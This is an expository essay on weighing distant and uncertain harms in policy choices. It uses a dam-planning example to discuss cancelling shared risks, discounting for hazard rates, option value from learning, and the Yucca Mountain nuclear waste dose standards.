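Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of everyone leaving the valley before year 40, and let W be the value of the valley's future if they do. Plan A is worth 10 + 0.1W − 0.9 × 20 = −8 + 0.1W, and Plan B is worth 8 + 0.1W. W cancels, so the planner does not need to know it. The yields of 10 and 8 keep their full weight because they arrive before anyone could leave. The loss keeps 90 per cent of its weight, so Plan B is still far better. Plan A would be better only if the chance of everyone leaving exceeded 90 per cent. The planner should not apply this 10 per cent discount to the loss if the 2 per cent already allows for an empty valley.

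The old dam adds the same loss to both plans, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged. But an event that makes the choice irrelevant, such as the valley becoming empty, removes the later difference between the plans, so the chance of it reduces the weight of that difference.

Mintz-Woo also converts these probabilities into an annual rate, 1/p^(1/t) − 1, where t is the number of years. The article introduces p as the probability of the event, but the formula matches the article's figures only if p is the probability that the event has *not* happened. For the valley, p = 0.9 and t = 40 give a rate of about 0.26 per cent a year. Using p = 0.1 would give 5.9 per cent, the rate at which Plan A and Plan B are worth the same. The slip does not affect the five steps above. Mintz-Woo's tentative estimate for climate policy is only about 0.12 per cent a year.

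Mintz-Woo accepts that real situations never meet the two conditions, because large policies have side effects that no model captures. But a small departure from the conditions may not matter. With the old dam present, Plan A leads Plan B by 2. Plan A stays ahead if it raises the chance of the old dam failing by less than 0.2 percentage points, or the loss from a failure by less than 100. A planner can therefore ignore a risk that is nearly the same under both plans if the remaining difference is small compared with the lead. Checking this requires at least a rough estimate of the loss, which isn't needed when the risk cancels exactly.

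### Shared events with unequal costs

An event can be equally likely under every option and still do more harm under one of them. Mintz-Woo's example is a plague unrelated to climate. No climate policy in the model makes the plague more or less likely, but earlier policies may have affected the size of the population, and a smaller population has fewer people to infect. The plague is exogenous, but its harm can differ between options, so that harm does not cancel out when the options are compared.

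Suppose that an epidemic has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the valley in year 40, and that neither plan carries any other risk. Under Plan A, people move from scattered farms into a crowded town, where the epidemic would cause a loss of 1,250 instead of 1,000. The expected losses are 25 under Plan A and 20 under Plan B, so the plans are worth −15 and −12. Plan A's lead of 2 has become a deficit of 3, although its builders cannot affect whether the epidemic comes.

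The effect can also favour Plan A. If its higher yield pays for a hospital that reduces the loss from the epidemic to 900, its lead grows from 2 to 4. A planner therefore has to consider both how many people would be exposed under each plan and how well they would cope. Similarly, an earthquake is equally likely whichever way engineers build a dam, but it would probably do more damage to a less stable design. Engineers therefore have reason to consider earthquakes when choosing between designs, even though nobody can prevent them.

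Comparing averages can hide a change in exposure. In Pearl's medical example, better detection moves people from the group doctors consider healthy to the group they consider ill. Average lifespan can then rise in both groups, even though no treatment has improved, if those who move are less healthy than the rest of the healthy group but healthier than the patients they join. A planner who compares average losses separately for the valley and the hills can be misled in the same way if one plan moves people between them.

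Some outside events would make the choice matter more. Mintz-Woo imagines an asteroid impact that doubles the effect of climate policy on later outcomes, but knows of no way this could happen. Such an event is easier to imagine in the valley, where a new town below Plan A's dam could double the harm from a failure. If there is a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will build such a town, whichever plan the planner chooses, Plan A's expected loss rises from 20 to 22. A positive discount rate would lower this figure, when it should be higher. Mintz-Woo prefers to include such events explicitly in the model.

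### When the planner does not simply add outcomes

Whether a shared risk cancels also depends on how the planner combines the possible outcomes. An expected value is a sum, so a term shared by every option always drops out of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory, which applies this rule to utilities, the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It lists risk aversion as one of four main challenges to the theory.

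The Allais paradox is a well-known example. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both options include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. If that shared part becomes an 89 per cent chance of nothing, the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people prefer the chance of $5 million. Changing the shared part reverses their preference, which violates Savage's axiom.

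The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows such choices. As Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, an outcome's weight in this theory depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something better. To value an option, the planner starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak uses r(p) = p² for a cautious person, who treats an even chance of an improvement as worth a quarter of that improvement.

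If Plan A yields 10 for certain and Plan B yields 8 for certain, the risk from the old dam still cancels out of this cautious planner's comparison. It no longer does if Plan A instead offers an even chance of 31 or nothing, independent of the dam. Without the dam, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 31 = 7.75, so the planner prefers the certain 8. With the dam, the gamble can result in −1,000, −969, 0 or 31, with probabilities of 1, 1, 49 and 49 per cent. Its value is −1,000 + 0.99² × 31 + 0.98² × 969 + 0.49² × 31 = −31.55, and the planner now prefers it to the certain 8, which is worth −31.60 with the dam.

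| Option | Value without the old dam | Value with the old dam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 10 | −29.60 |
| 8 for certain | 8 | −31.60 |
| Even chance of 31 or nothing | 7.75 | −31.55 |

The preference changes because the gamble might pay out when the dam has failed. The 31 would then slightly improve one of the planner's worst results, and a cautious planner gives those results extra weight. The dam raises the overall weight on the 31 from 0.25 to about 0.26. With these numbers, this small increase reverses the choice only if the prize is between about 30.8 and 32.

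Buchak accepts that, in this theory, the value of one part of an option depends on the other parts. To the objection that this makes decisions unmanageable, she replies that some simplifications are still possible. For example, the planner can evaluate two groups of outcomes separately if everything in one group is worse than everything in the other, as is true of the outcomes with and without a dam failure. Compared with the certain 8, the gamble contributes 0.24 less to the total from the outcomes in which the dam holds and 0.29 more from those in which it fails. Although the planner can calculate the two groups separately, the comparison still has to include the outcomes in which the dam fails.

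Every real choice comes with background risks to a person's health and income. Critics have argued that the theory no longer produces the usual Allais choices once it includes these risks. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) defends the theory against this criticism.

A shared risk of losing money can also change the choice of a planner that maximises expected utility. Suppose the planner's utility is the square root of its wealth, and it has 100. It can take a certain gain of 10 or a gamble with an even chance of gaining 21 or nothing. The certain gain gives a utility of √110, or about 10.488, and the gamble gives an expected utility of 10.5, so the planner gambles. Now add a 2 per cent chance of losing the original 100, which is the same under both options and independent of the gamble. The expected utility is then about 10.342 for the certain gain and 10.336 for the gamble, so the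 planner takes the certain gain. The background risk makes the planner more cautious in this case, whereas with the old dam it made the planner choose the gamble.

This second reversal does not violate the sure-thing principle. Losing 100 reduces expected utility by about 7.3 for a planner who took the certain 10 and by about 8.2 for one who took the gamble, because the gamble may leave the planner with nothing. The same monetary loss therefore reduces value by different amounts, as the epidemic does under the two plans. Before leaving a shared loss out of a comparison, a planner should check that it reduces value by the same amount under each option.

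### Before and after the choice

A planner comparing Plan A with Plan B has good reason to leave out the old dam's 2 per cent risk of failure if a failure would cause the same loss under both plans, because the risk exists whichever plan the planner chooses. Plan A also carries its own 2 per cent risk, which exists only if the planner chooses Plan A. The expected loss from that risk therefore stays in the comparison, even though by year 40 the planner may have no more control over it than over the old dam.

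## Harms that cannot be monitored or corrected once started

If nobody can correct a harm later, the only way to avoid it is to choose differently at the start, so the first choice usually matters more. Some people draw the opposite conclusion and give the loss less weight because they won't be able to control it.

### What a later inspection is worth

Suppose that someone can inspect Plan A's dam in year 20 at no cost. The inspection catches 95 per cent of developing failures, and repairing one costs 20. The chance that a failure is developing is still 2 per cent, but most such failures now cost 20 instead of 1,000. The expected later loss is

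0.02 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 1.38

Plan A is therefore worth 10 − 1.38 = 8.62, slightly more than Plan B's 8. Without the inspection, it is worth −10.

One measure of the first choice's importance is how much a planner loses by choosing wrongly. With the inspection, mistakenly choosing Plan B loses 0.62, while without it, mistakenly choosing Plan A loses 18, about 29 times as much.

| Inspection in year 20 | Expected later loss | Plan A | Better plan |
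|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −10 | B |
| Catches 50% of developing failures | 10.2 | −0.2 | B |
| Catches 90% | 2.36 | 7.64 | B |
| Catches 95% | 1.38 | 8.62 | A |
| Catches 95%, but a repair costs 60 | 2.14 | 7.86 | B |
| Catches 95%, but 5% of sound dams also get a needless repair | 2.36 | 7.64 | B |

If repairs cost 20, inspection must catch about 92 per cent of developing failures to justify Plan A, and false alarms can eliminate the plan's advantage. An inspector relying on the instruments at Córrego do Feijão would have caught nothing. How much a planner can expect from monitoring depends on whether the failure gives any warning.

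Monitoring and correction are also of little use without each other. Finding a failure that nobody can repair reduces the loss only if people can move out of the way. Repairing the dam in year 20 without inspecting it would cost 20 in every case, which equals the expected loss the repair was meant to prevent.

In some cases, losing the inspection makes the first choice less important. If the chance of the loss were 0.3 per cent, Plan A would be worth 7 without the inspection and about 9.8 with it. A wrong choice would lower the value by 1 without the inspection and by 1.8 with it. Losing the inspection still makes Plan A worse, so it is no reason to disregard the loss.

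### Learning before an irreversible step

A planner may also be able to wait and learn more before committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this possibility adds to the value of preserving a natural area if developing it would be irreversible. Economists call the added value quasi-option value. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. The argument does not assume that the planner dislikes risk, so it applies to one that maximises expected value.

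Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derives quasi-option value in a model with two periods. In the first, a decision-maker either preserves an ecosystem or develops it, and development is permanent. If it preserves the ecosystem, it can choose again in the second period. Let θ stand for the facts that are uncertain at first, such as how valuable the ecosystem will turn out to be. Let u₁ be the value received in the first period and u₂ the value received in the second, which depends on both choices and on θ. Writing 1 for developing and 0 for preserving, the value of developing at once is

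D = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

The value of preserving the ecosystem for now depends on what the decision-maker can do later:

- If it can never develop, the value is N = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].
- If it can develop later but learns nothing in the meantime, the value is P = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x, θ)], where x is its second choice, either 0 or 1.
- If it learns θ before making the second choice, the value is L = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x, θ)].

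P and L differ only in whether the decision-maker averages over θ before or after picking the best x. Without learning, it has to pick one x for every possible θ, whereas learning lets it pick the best x for the true θ. L is never lower than P, because a decision-maker who has learned θ can still make the choice it would have made without learning it. The quasi-option value is L − P. Traeger calls P − N the simple option value, which is the value of being able to go ahead later without learning anything more.

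The usual test for a project is whether its net present value, D − N, is positive. But the decision-maker should develop at once only if D is greater than L. Subtracting N from both sides gives

D − N > (L − P) + (P − N)

The net present value must therefore exceed the quasi-option value and the simple option value combined.

In the numerical example, suppose the chance of the loss under Plan A is only 0.1 per cent, so Plan A is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and beats Plan B by 1. The planner can also start with Plan B and switch to Plan A in year 5, when a survey of the ground will show whether the loss would occur. Switching adds only 1.5 to Plan B's yield, instead of 2, because of the delay.

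| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Plan A at once (D) | 9 |
| Plan B for good (N) | 8 |
| Plan B, then Plan A without a survey (P) | 8 + 1.5 − 1 = 8.5 |
| Plan B, then Plan A if the survey finds no problem (L) | 8 + 0.999 × 1.5 ≈ 9.5 |

The simple option value is 0.5 and the quasi-option value is about 1. Their sum exceeds Plan A's lead of 1 in a direct comparison, so the planner should start with Plan B.

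Waiting is worth less to an impatient planner. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing, so its net present value is 1. A decision-maker who waits learns the return and invests only if it is 4, but discounts the result by a factor β. Waiting is then worth 3β/2, the sum of a simple option value of β and a quasi-option value of β/2, so it is better than investing now only if β is above two thirds. A planner whose rewards stop before the second period in effect has a β of zero, so it gains nothing from learning and has no reason of its own to keep its options open.

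Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a related concept from finance widely known in 1994. Their option value is how much better the best choice is when the decision-maker can wait and learn than when the decision is now or never. In the survey example, it is about 0.5 (9.5 minus 9). Traeger shows that either concept leads to the right decision when used with its own rule. Under Dixit and Pindyck's rule, any positive option value is a reason to wait. Someone who instead checked whether Plan A's lead of 1 exceeded this 0.5 would wrongly choose Plan A at once.

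### When the result weakens or reverses

The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more, all of which the OECD includes in its account of quasi-option value. The OECD also points out that the costs of a protective policy may be irreversible, which means a precaution can close off options too.

Suppose that Plan A again has a 2 per cent chance of the loss, and that a survey in year 5 will show whether the loss would occur. If it would, engineers can still make Plan A safe at a cost of 3. Plan A is then worth 10 − 0.02 × 3 = 9.94. A planner who chose Plan B at the start would give up 2 for certain to avoid an expected cost of 0.06. In this case, the planner may regret committing to Plan B, because Plan A leaves more room to act on the survey result.

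Climate policy involves both kinds of commitment, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time and a power company cannot recover money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. The economist Charles Kolstad compared the two in a climate model in 1996 and found that the sunk investment had the stronger effect, which favours somewhat weaker emission controls at first. Irreversibility matters only if somebody may later want to reverse the step. A government that gets bad news about the climate can often respond well enough by cutting future emissions. Past emissions constrain it only if it would want to remove carbon dioxide from the air and can't. This could matter a lot if severe damage is likely enough, so Kolstad's result depends on what the model assumes about damage.

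The direction of the effect is also less certain when the first choice is a matter of degree. In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general condition under which the prospect of better information makes a decision-maker take a smaller irreversible step. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that even simple climate models do not meet this condition, so the prospect of learning may either raise or lower the best initial level of emissions. Someone who expects to learn more and be able to respond needs less protection in advance. For example, the prospect of the inspection in year 20 moves the planner from Plan B to Plan A.

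Finally, a planner should ask where better information will come from before waiting for it, because waiting may reveal nothing. Suppose, in the example with a 0.1 per cent risk, that no survey is possible and only operating Plan A reveals a problem in the ground. Starting with Plan B then has no quasi-option value and is worth at most 8.5, while starting with Plan A is worth 9. If the operator could also repair the problem for 20, Plan A would be worth 9.98. A small trial of Plan A might be better still.

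### Predicting or assuming one's later choices

Plan A is worth 8.62 only if somebody carries out the inspection in year 20 and pays for any repair. If the probability of this is q, Plan A is worth −10 + 18.62q, which beats Plan B only if q is above about 97 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, Plan A is worth 7.69 and Plan B is better.

If the planner itself is to carry out the inspection, it is unclear whether q is a forecast or a decision. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, where someone lacks knowledge (such as whether a book is a translation), from agentive uncertainty, where they have not decided (such as whether they will read the book). A person in full control of their later actions can settle the whole series of choices in advance, but a person without that control should treat their later choices as they would treat somebody else's. The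 hardest cases are those in which people do not know how much control they have.

Hansson's main example is someone who plans to go to the gym twice a week and is considering a twelve-month membership. The membership saves money if they keep to the plan. Most beginners do not, so an adviser might tell them to pay for each visit until they have formed the habit. But buying the membership might help them keep to the plan. Hansson finds both approaches reasonable here but thinks other cases are clearer. A secret agent who carries unusually sensitive information should not volunteer for a dangerous mission just because she has resolved never to talk under torture. But a woman who wants to stay faithful to her partner should not keep drinking in a bar with another man and tell herself that trying to resist would be pointless.

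The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example of this problem in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. He could do this, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review. These outcomes rank in the same order as Plan A with the inspection (8.62), Plan B (8) and Plan A without the inspection (−10).

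Jackson and Pargetter argued that Procrastinate ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome. This view is called actualism. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take. They object that actualism lets him escape an obligation because of his own laziness, so that people with worse habits have fewer duties. Actualists can reply that if he accepts, the editor will still have no review, even though he could have written one. They can also still criticise him. Jackson and Pargetter thought that he ought to accept and write the review, although he ought not to accept. Many people find this combination hard to believe. Douglas Portmore and others take a middle position, in which he may count on writing the review only if he can ensure it by what he resolves now.

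Prediction seems the better approach for an expected-value calculation, because the consequences of Plan A depend on whether the inspection takes place, not just on whether the planner is able to carry it out. The possibilist is still right that a planner should not treat its own negligence as fixed. If it can raise q from 50 to 99 per cent by making arrangements today, it should compare Plan B with Plan A plus those arrangements.

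A planner's reward horizon is good evidence of what it will do later. If a repair in year 20 costs 20 and prevents a certain loss of 1,000 in year 40, a planner whose rewards stop in year 10 would gain nothing by paying for it. A planner with a ten-year moving window would also refuse, because in year 20 its window ends in year 29. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.944 would pay, because in year 20 the loss still counts as about 316. A planner that cannot rely on wanting to make the repair later has little reason to rely on the inspection.

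Hansson also considers how doctors talk to patients who are trying to stop smoking. Doctors tell patients that they can stop if they try, but when a patient fails, they tend to look for ways to change the circumstances instead of blaming the patient. Hansson thinks this is sensible because confidence improves the chance of success and blame reduces it. People find it hard to treat themselves the same way, and Hansson suggests that overestimating their own control may sometimes help them instead. Overestimating control would be dangerous for the planner. If the real chance of an inspection is 50 per cent, a planner who is confident that it will happen chooses Plan A, worth −0.69, over Plan B, worth 8.

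The dispute about Procrastinate does not arise if somebody else has to do the inspection. Hansson observes that a student's grade may be undecided for the teacher but merely unknown to the student. Similarly, whoever is in charge in year 20 will decide whether to inspect the dam, and today's planner can only predict that decision. Even a possibilist has to predict it, because successors' choices are not among the planner's own options.

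### Why regulators do not rely on guarding nuclear waste

The successors who have to deal with nuclear waste may live thousands of years from now. Neptunium-237, one of the substances in the waste, has a half-life of over two million years, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling on waste disposal in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). By comparison, recorded history covers about 5,000 years.

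A country can keep its radioactive waste in guarded stores or bury it deep underground and seal the site. Storage lets later generations use a better treatment if they find one. But every generation has to maintain the stores, and a single period of neglect could cause a serious release. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) cites an international committee that preferred burial because stores might be neglected by "future societies whose structural stability should not be presumed".

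The planner needs to be about 97 per cent sure that the inspection in year 20 will take place. If the responsible institution has the same chance of lapsing every year, that annual chance can be at most about 0.17 per cent. An institution this reliable would have an 18 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than one chance in ten million of lasting 10,000 years. Real institutions do not lapse at a constant rate, and others may take over their duties, but nobody could defend near-certainty over such periods.

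Regulators therefore limit how long an operator may rely on institutional control, meaning guards, maintenance, monitoring and restrictions on land use. Under the agency's general rule for repositories, an operator predicting how well a site will perform may count on active controls for no more than 100 years after disposal. The guards may stay longer, but the site must be safe enough if they leave after a century.

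"Passive safety" is safety that does not depend on anybody's later action. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires operators of radioactive waste sites to achieve it as far as possible and to minimise the need for action after closure. Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, is the best-known design of this kind in the United States. According to the D.C. Circuit, the plan was to put up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in metal containers under drip shields, in tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. The containers and shields would keep water away from the waste. The rock would limit the water reaching the containers and, once they failed, slow the escape of radioactive particles.

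Workers would seal the site only decades or centuries after the first burial. Until then, a later government could in principle remove the waste. The design therefore keeps removal possible for as long as the builders can reasonably expect somebody to be there to do it.

People could also damage a sealed repository, for instance by drilling into it after the records have disappeared. The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) concluded that nobody can assess how often this would happen in the far future. It recommended that regulators assume an intrusion occurs and calculate the consequences, to test how well the repository would withstand it.

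### The Yucca Mountain standards

In 1992, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write safety standards for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The agency's general rule at the time applied for 10,000 years, a limit for which the Academy's National Research Council found no scientific basis. The Council judged that scientists could assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository for about as long as the rock formation remained stable, on the order of one million years. The greatest risk might come tens to hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, or later, so a test that stopped at 10,000 years could miss it. The Council recommended that the standard cover the time of greatest risk, within the period of geological stability.

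The agency nevertheless chose 10,000 years in its 2001 rule. The rule limited the dose to 15 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living near the site with habits typical of the local population. The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, also had to project and publish the largest dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to it. EPA later said that growing uncertainty was its overriding reason for stopping at 10,000 years.

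Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because Congress had required the rule to be consistent with the Academy's findings, and the period contradicted them. The court did not decide that 15 millirem was too high, or that a regulator must always protect people a million years from now.

The agency proposed a second limit of 350 millirem in 2005 and, after public criticism, adopted 100 millirem in 2008.

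| Time after disposal | 2001 rule | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirem a year | 15 millirem a year | 15 millirem a year |
| From 10,000 to 1 million years | Projection only, no limit | 350 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |

The average American receives 300 millirem of natural radiation a year, according to a widely cited estimate. EPA estimates that the 15 millirem limit corresponds to an annual risk of fatal cancer of about 9 in a million, and the 100 millirem limit to about 58 in a million. International bodies also recommend 100 millirem as the limit for the public's total exposure from human activities other than medicine. The National Research Council noted that national authorities typically allow waste disposal to account for only 10 to 30 millirem of that total.

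The 2008 rule also changed how regulators would judge compliance. The Department of Energy simulates the repository many times with different assumptions, which produces a range of doses. The 2005 proposal would have compared the median of these doses with the later limit, because a few extreme results can strongly affect the mean. The final rule uses the mean. This choice matters for a case like Plan A, where the median loss is zero because nothing goes wrong in 98 per cent of cases. A regulator who looked only at the median would approve Plan A, even though its mean loss is 20.

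The Department of Energy applied for a licence for a nuclear waste repository in June 2008 and asked to withdraw the application in 2010. The U.S. Court of Appeals (2012) wrote that most used fuel would stay in cooling pools until a permanent solution was available, and cited a forecast of up to 150,000 metric tons of it by 2050. The delay had left the waste in storage that people must keep maintaining, although the argument for burial was that nobody should have to depend on such maintenance indefinitely.

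### Whether to discount doses in the far future

The 2008 rule permits a dose nearly seven times as high after 10,000 years as before. The two dose limits imply a weight of 0.15 on later doses, which is the same in year 20,000 as in year 900,000. Under a conventional discount rate, the weight would keep shrinking with time. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would outweigh 10⁴³ deaths in 10,000 years, so no leak that far in the future could ever matter.

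EPA defended the higher limit mainly by citing uncertainty. Its analysts modelled a hypothetical repository whose mean dose was exactly 15 millirem at 10,000 years and followed it to the time of its highest dose. The spread between low and high projections grew about a hundredfold. The agency concluded that a model could not reliably distinguish small differences in dose so far ahead. Nobody could confirm the projections by measurement either. EPA found a similar attitude in other countries. Sweden, for example, required quantitative analysis for the first 1,000 years and accepted a more qualitative assessment afterwards. Switzerland was the only country with a numerical limit that extended to a million years.

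The true dose could be far above the projection as well as far below it, and the mean already accounts for both possibilities, so a wider spread is no reason to expect a lower dose. Uncertainty would justify a higher limit if the projections were systematically too high. The agency suggested that they might be, because analysts often respond to uncertainty with pessimistic assumptions, but in that case the direct remedy is to correct the assumptions. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice the agency cites, says that regulators could give distant doses less weight because of the uncertainty, but it has also warned against interpreting an allowance for uncertainty as a reduction in the protection of future generations.

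The agency also argued on practical grounds that engineers cannot build containers that last indefinitely, so some release is likely eventually, and that a standard no site could meet might leave the waste above ground. This is a reason to compare burial with the real alternatives, even for someone who gives later deaths full weight. The National Research Council wrote that a uniform limit would satisfy the principle that future people should face no greater risk than people would accept today, but it left the choice of principle to social judgement.

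Two other arguments for discounting depend on what later people will be able to do. The first is that medicine may find a cure for cancer, which would make a given dose less harmful, but the standards assume present medical knowledge. The second is that a government could invest a small sum now to compensate victims later. Parfit pointed out that this argument works only if somebody actually pays them. For a leak in 10,000 years, an institution would have to maintain the fund until then and identify which cancers the leak had caused. Regulators do not rely on guards for more than a century, and they have no better reason to rely on the fund's trustees for longer than that.

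## Discounting for the chance that the harm never arrives

A harm expected in year 40 may never arrive because something else happens first. For example, everyone may have left the valley below Plan A's dam. More can happen in forty years than in ten, so the chance that a harm will still matter falls the longer it is delayed. A planner can account for this with a discount rate without caring any less about later people.

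### From a hazard rate to a discount factor

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that such an event occurs, given that it has not already occurred. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate it with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the berries first, so the longer they take to ripen, the less the bird can expect from them.

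Let s(t) be the probability that the event has not occurred by time t. If the hazard rate is constant at h, then s falls by the fraction h·dt in each short interval dt, so ds/dt = −h·s. Since s is 1 at the start, the solution is

s(t) = exp(−ht)

If the event would cancel a reward or loss, the expected value of that reward or loss is its size multiplied by exp(−ht). This is the same as geometric discounting with a yearly factor of γ = exp(−h). A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year gives a factor of about 0.990, so a loss in year 40 counts for 67 per cent of its size.

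Fedus and colleagues show the same equivalence in reinforcement learning. A program that discounts by γ in a safe environment gives every action the same value as one that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of the process ending at each step.

A hazard rate can also describe the harm itself, and then the chance that the harm has happened grows with time. If Plan A's dam had a constant hazard of about 0.05 per cent a year, its chance of having failed would be 2 per cent after 40 years and nearly 4 per cent after 80. The possibility that such a dam never fails is no reason to use a weight that shrinks with delay.

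### Whose survival matters

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, applied survival probabilities to people who do not know how long they will live. The expected value of a person's lifetime consumption in this model is

U = ∫ s(t)·α(t)·u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is consumption at age t, u is the utility it gives, s(t) is the probability of being alive at that age, and α(t) is any further discount for impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a version without α, so the survival probabilities are the only discount. An adult's risk of death rises with age, so a constant hazard rate is only an approximation.

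In Yaari's model, the person who may die is also the one who would have enjoyed the consumption. Similarly, a planner may discount its own later rewards and penalties for the chance that it will be gone by then. Suppose the planner will be penalized for the loss in year 40 only if it is still in office, and its chance of leaving is 5.6 per cent a year. The loss then has a tenth of its full weight for the planner, which values Plan A and Plan B equally. That chance of leaving implies an average stay of about 17 years, and a planner that expects a shorter stay prefers Plan A.

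The people below the dam would suffer the same flood whoever was in office, so the planner's departure is no reason to discount their loss. A planner may discount it only for the chance that the harm or its victims will not exist, or that the choice will no longer matter, as Mintz-Woo's principle allows.

Lenders charge for a similar risk. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* describes a contract in which a person receives $1 now and repays 1/(1 − p) only if still alive, where p is the chance of dying first. If p is 10 per cent, survivors repay about $1.11, which compensates the lender for the loans lost to deaths. The people in the valley bear the risk that the planner will no longer be there to pay, but nobody compensates them for it.

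### Estimates for humanity as a whole

The economist Nicholas Stern used a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for human extinction in a 2007 review of climate change for the British government, which implies a probability of about 10 per cent over a century. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* starts from Stern's figure and adds two other events that would make climate policy irrelevant.

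| Event | Assumed chance by 2100 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out for a reason unrelated to climate | 10% | 0.10% |
| People leave Earth and settle elsewhere | 1% | 0.01% |
| People stay on Earth but climate policy no longer affects them, for example because they live in enclosed settlements | 1% | 0.01% |
| Total | | 0.12% |

At a discount rate of 0.12 per cent a year, Plan A's later loss of 20 units still counts as about 19, so Plan A is worth about −9. The rate would have to be nearly fifty times as high to make Plan A as good as Plan B.

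The estimates are subjective. For extinction alone, Mintz-Woo gives a range of 0.05 to 0.42 per cent a year, corresponding to a chance of 5 to 50 per cent by 2100. The upper rate seems too low, because 0.42 per cent a year gives about a one in three chance over a century, and an even chance would require about 0.7 per cent. The article also treats as negligible the chance that artificial intelligence will free people from their physical surroundings, partly because predictions about AI have a poor record. But a poor record makes the probability uncertain and doesn't show that it is low.

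### Less likely or less important

Parfit objected that a discount rate based on probability "mis-states our moral view", because people who use one believe that distant harms are less likely but end up claiming that they are less important. Mintz-Woo replies that a discount factor only determines how much a future harm should count in a present decision. A coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails is worth £5 beforehand, although neither outcome pays £5. Similarly, a planner can give a later death a present weight of 0.95 and still believe that, if it occurs, it will be as bad as any other death.

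This answers Parfit as long as the planner remembers what the rate stands for. An official who takes 0.12 per cent from a manual may not know this, and may apply the rate to the wrong harms. Settling on another planet would free people from the effects of climate policy but not from inherited genetic damage, which they would take with them. A planner considering a policy that risks such damage should therefore leave out the 0.01 per cent for settlement elsewhere.

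The philosopher John Broome prefers to list the possible futures with their probabilities, so that everyone can see the reason for each weight. Mintz-Woo accepts that this would be ideal and give the same result, but thinks a discount rate has a practical advantage because the planner does not have to decide how good or bad human extinction would be. This advantage seems smaller than the article suggests, because a planner can list extinction as an outcome and cancel its value without knowing it, just as W cancelled for the empty valley. A discount rate is still convenient in economic models that already have a place for one.

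The philosopher Simon Caney takes nearly the opposite view to Mintz-Woo. According to Mintz-Woo, Caney holds that risk is no reason to discount, and that people should act on climate change as if its harmful effects were certain. A planner who applied this view to Plan A would count the full 1,000. The planner would also treat a dam with a 2 per cent chance of failing the same as one with a 90 per cent chance, and would see no benefit in making the second as safe as the first.

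### When the hazard rate is uncertain

Assuming a known, constant hazard rate gives implausible results over long periods. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years. The evidence for this rate is too weak to justify near-certainty that humanity will die out in that time, because the true rate could be much lower.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied what happens when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose the planner's beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. To find the chance of surviving to time t, the planner averages exp(−ht) over all possible values of h:

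s(t) = ∫ (1/k)·exp(−h/k)·exp(−ht) dh = (1/k) ÷ (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

Integrating over all possible hazard rates, from zero to infinity, gives the hyperbolic weight that researchers have found in the choices of people and animals, although each hazard rate on its own would give a geometric weight.

| Delay | Weight if the hazard is known to be 0.12% a year | Weight if the hazard is uncertain with a mean of 0.12% |
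|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.953 | 0.954 |
| 100 years | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 years | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 years | 0.000006 | 0.08 |

Uncertainty about the hazard hardly changes the loss's weight in year 40 when the hazard is this low, but it changes the weight much more at higher rates. If the hazard is known to be about 5.8 per cent a year, Plan A and Plan B are worth the same. If the hazard is uncertain but has the same mean, the loss keeps 30 per cent of its weight instead of 10 per cent. This reduces Plan A's value to 3.9, so Plan B is better.

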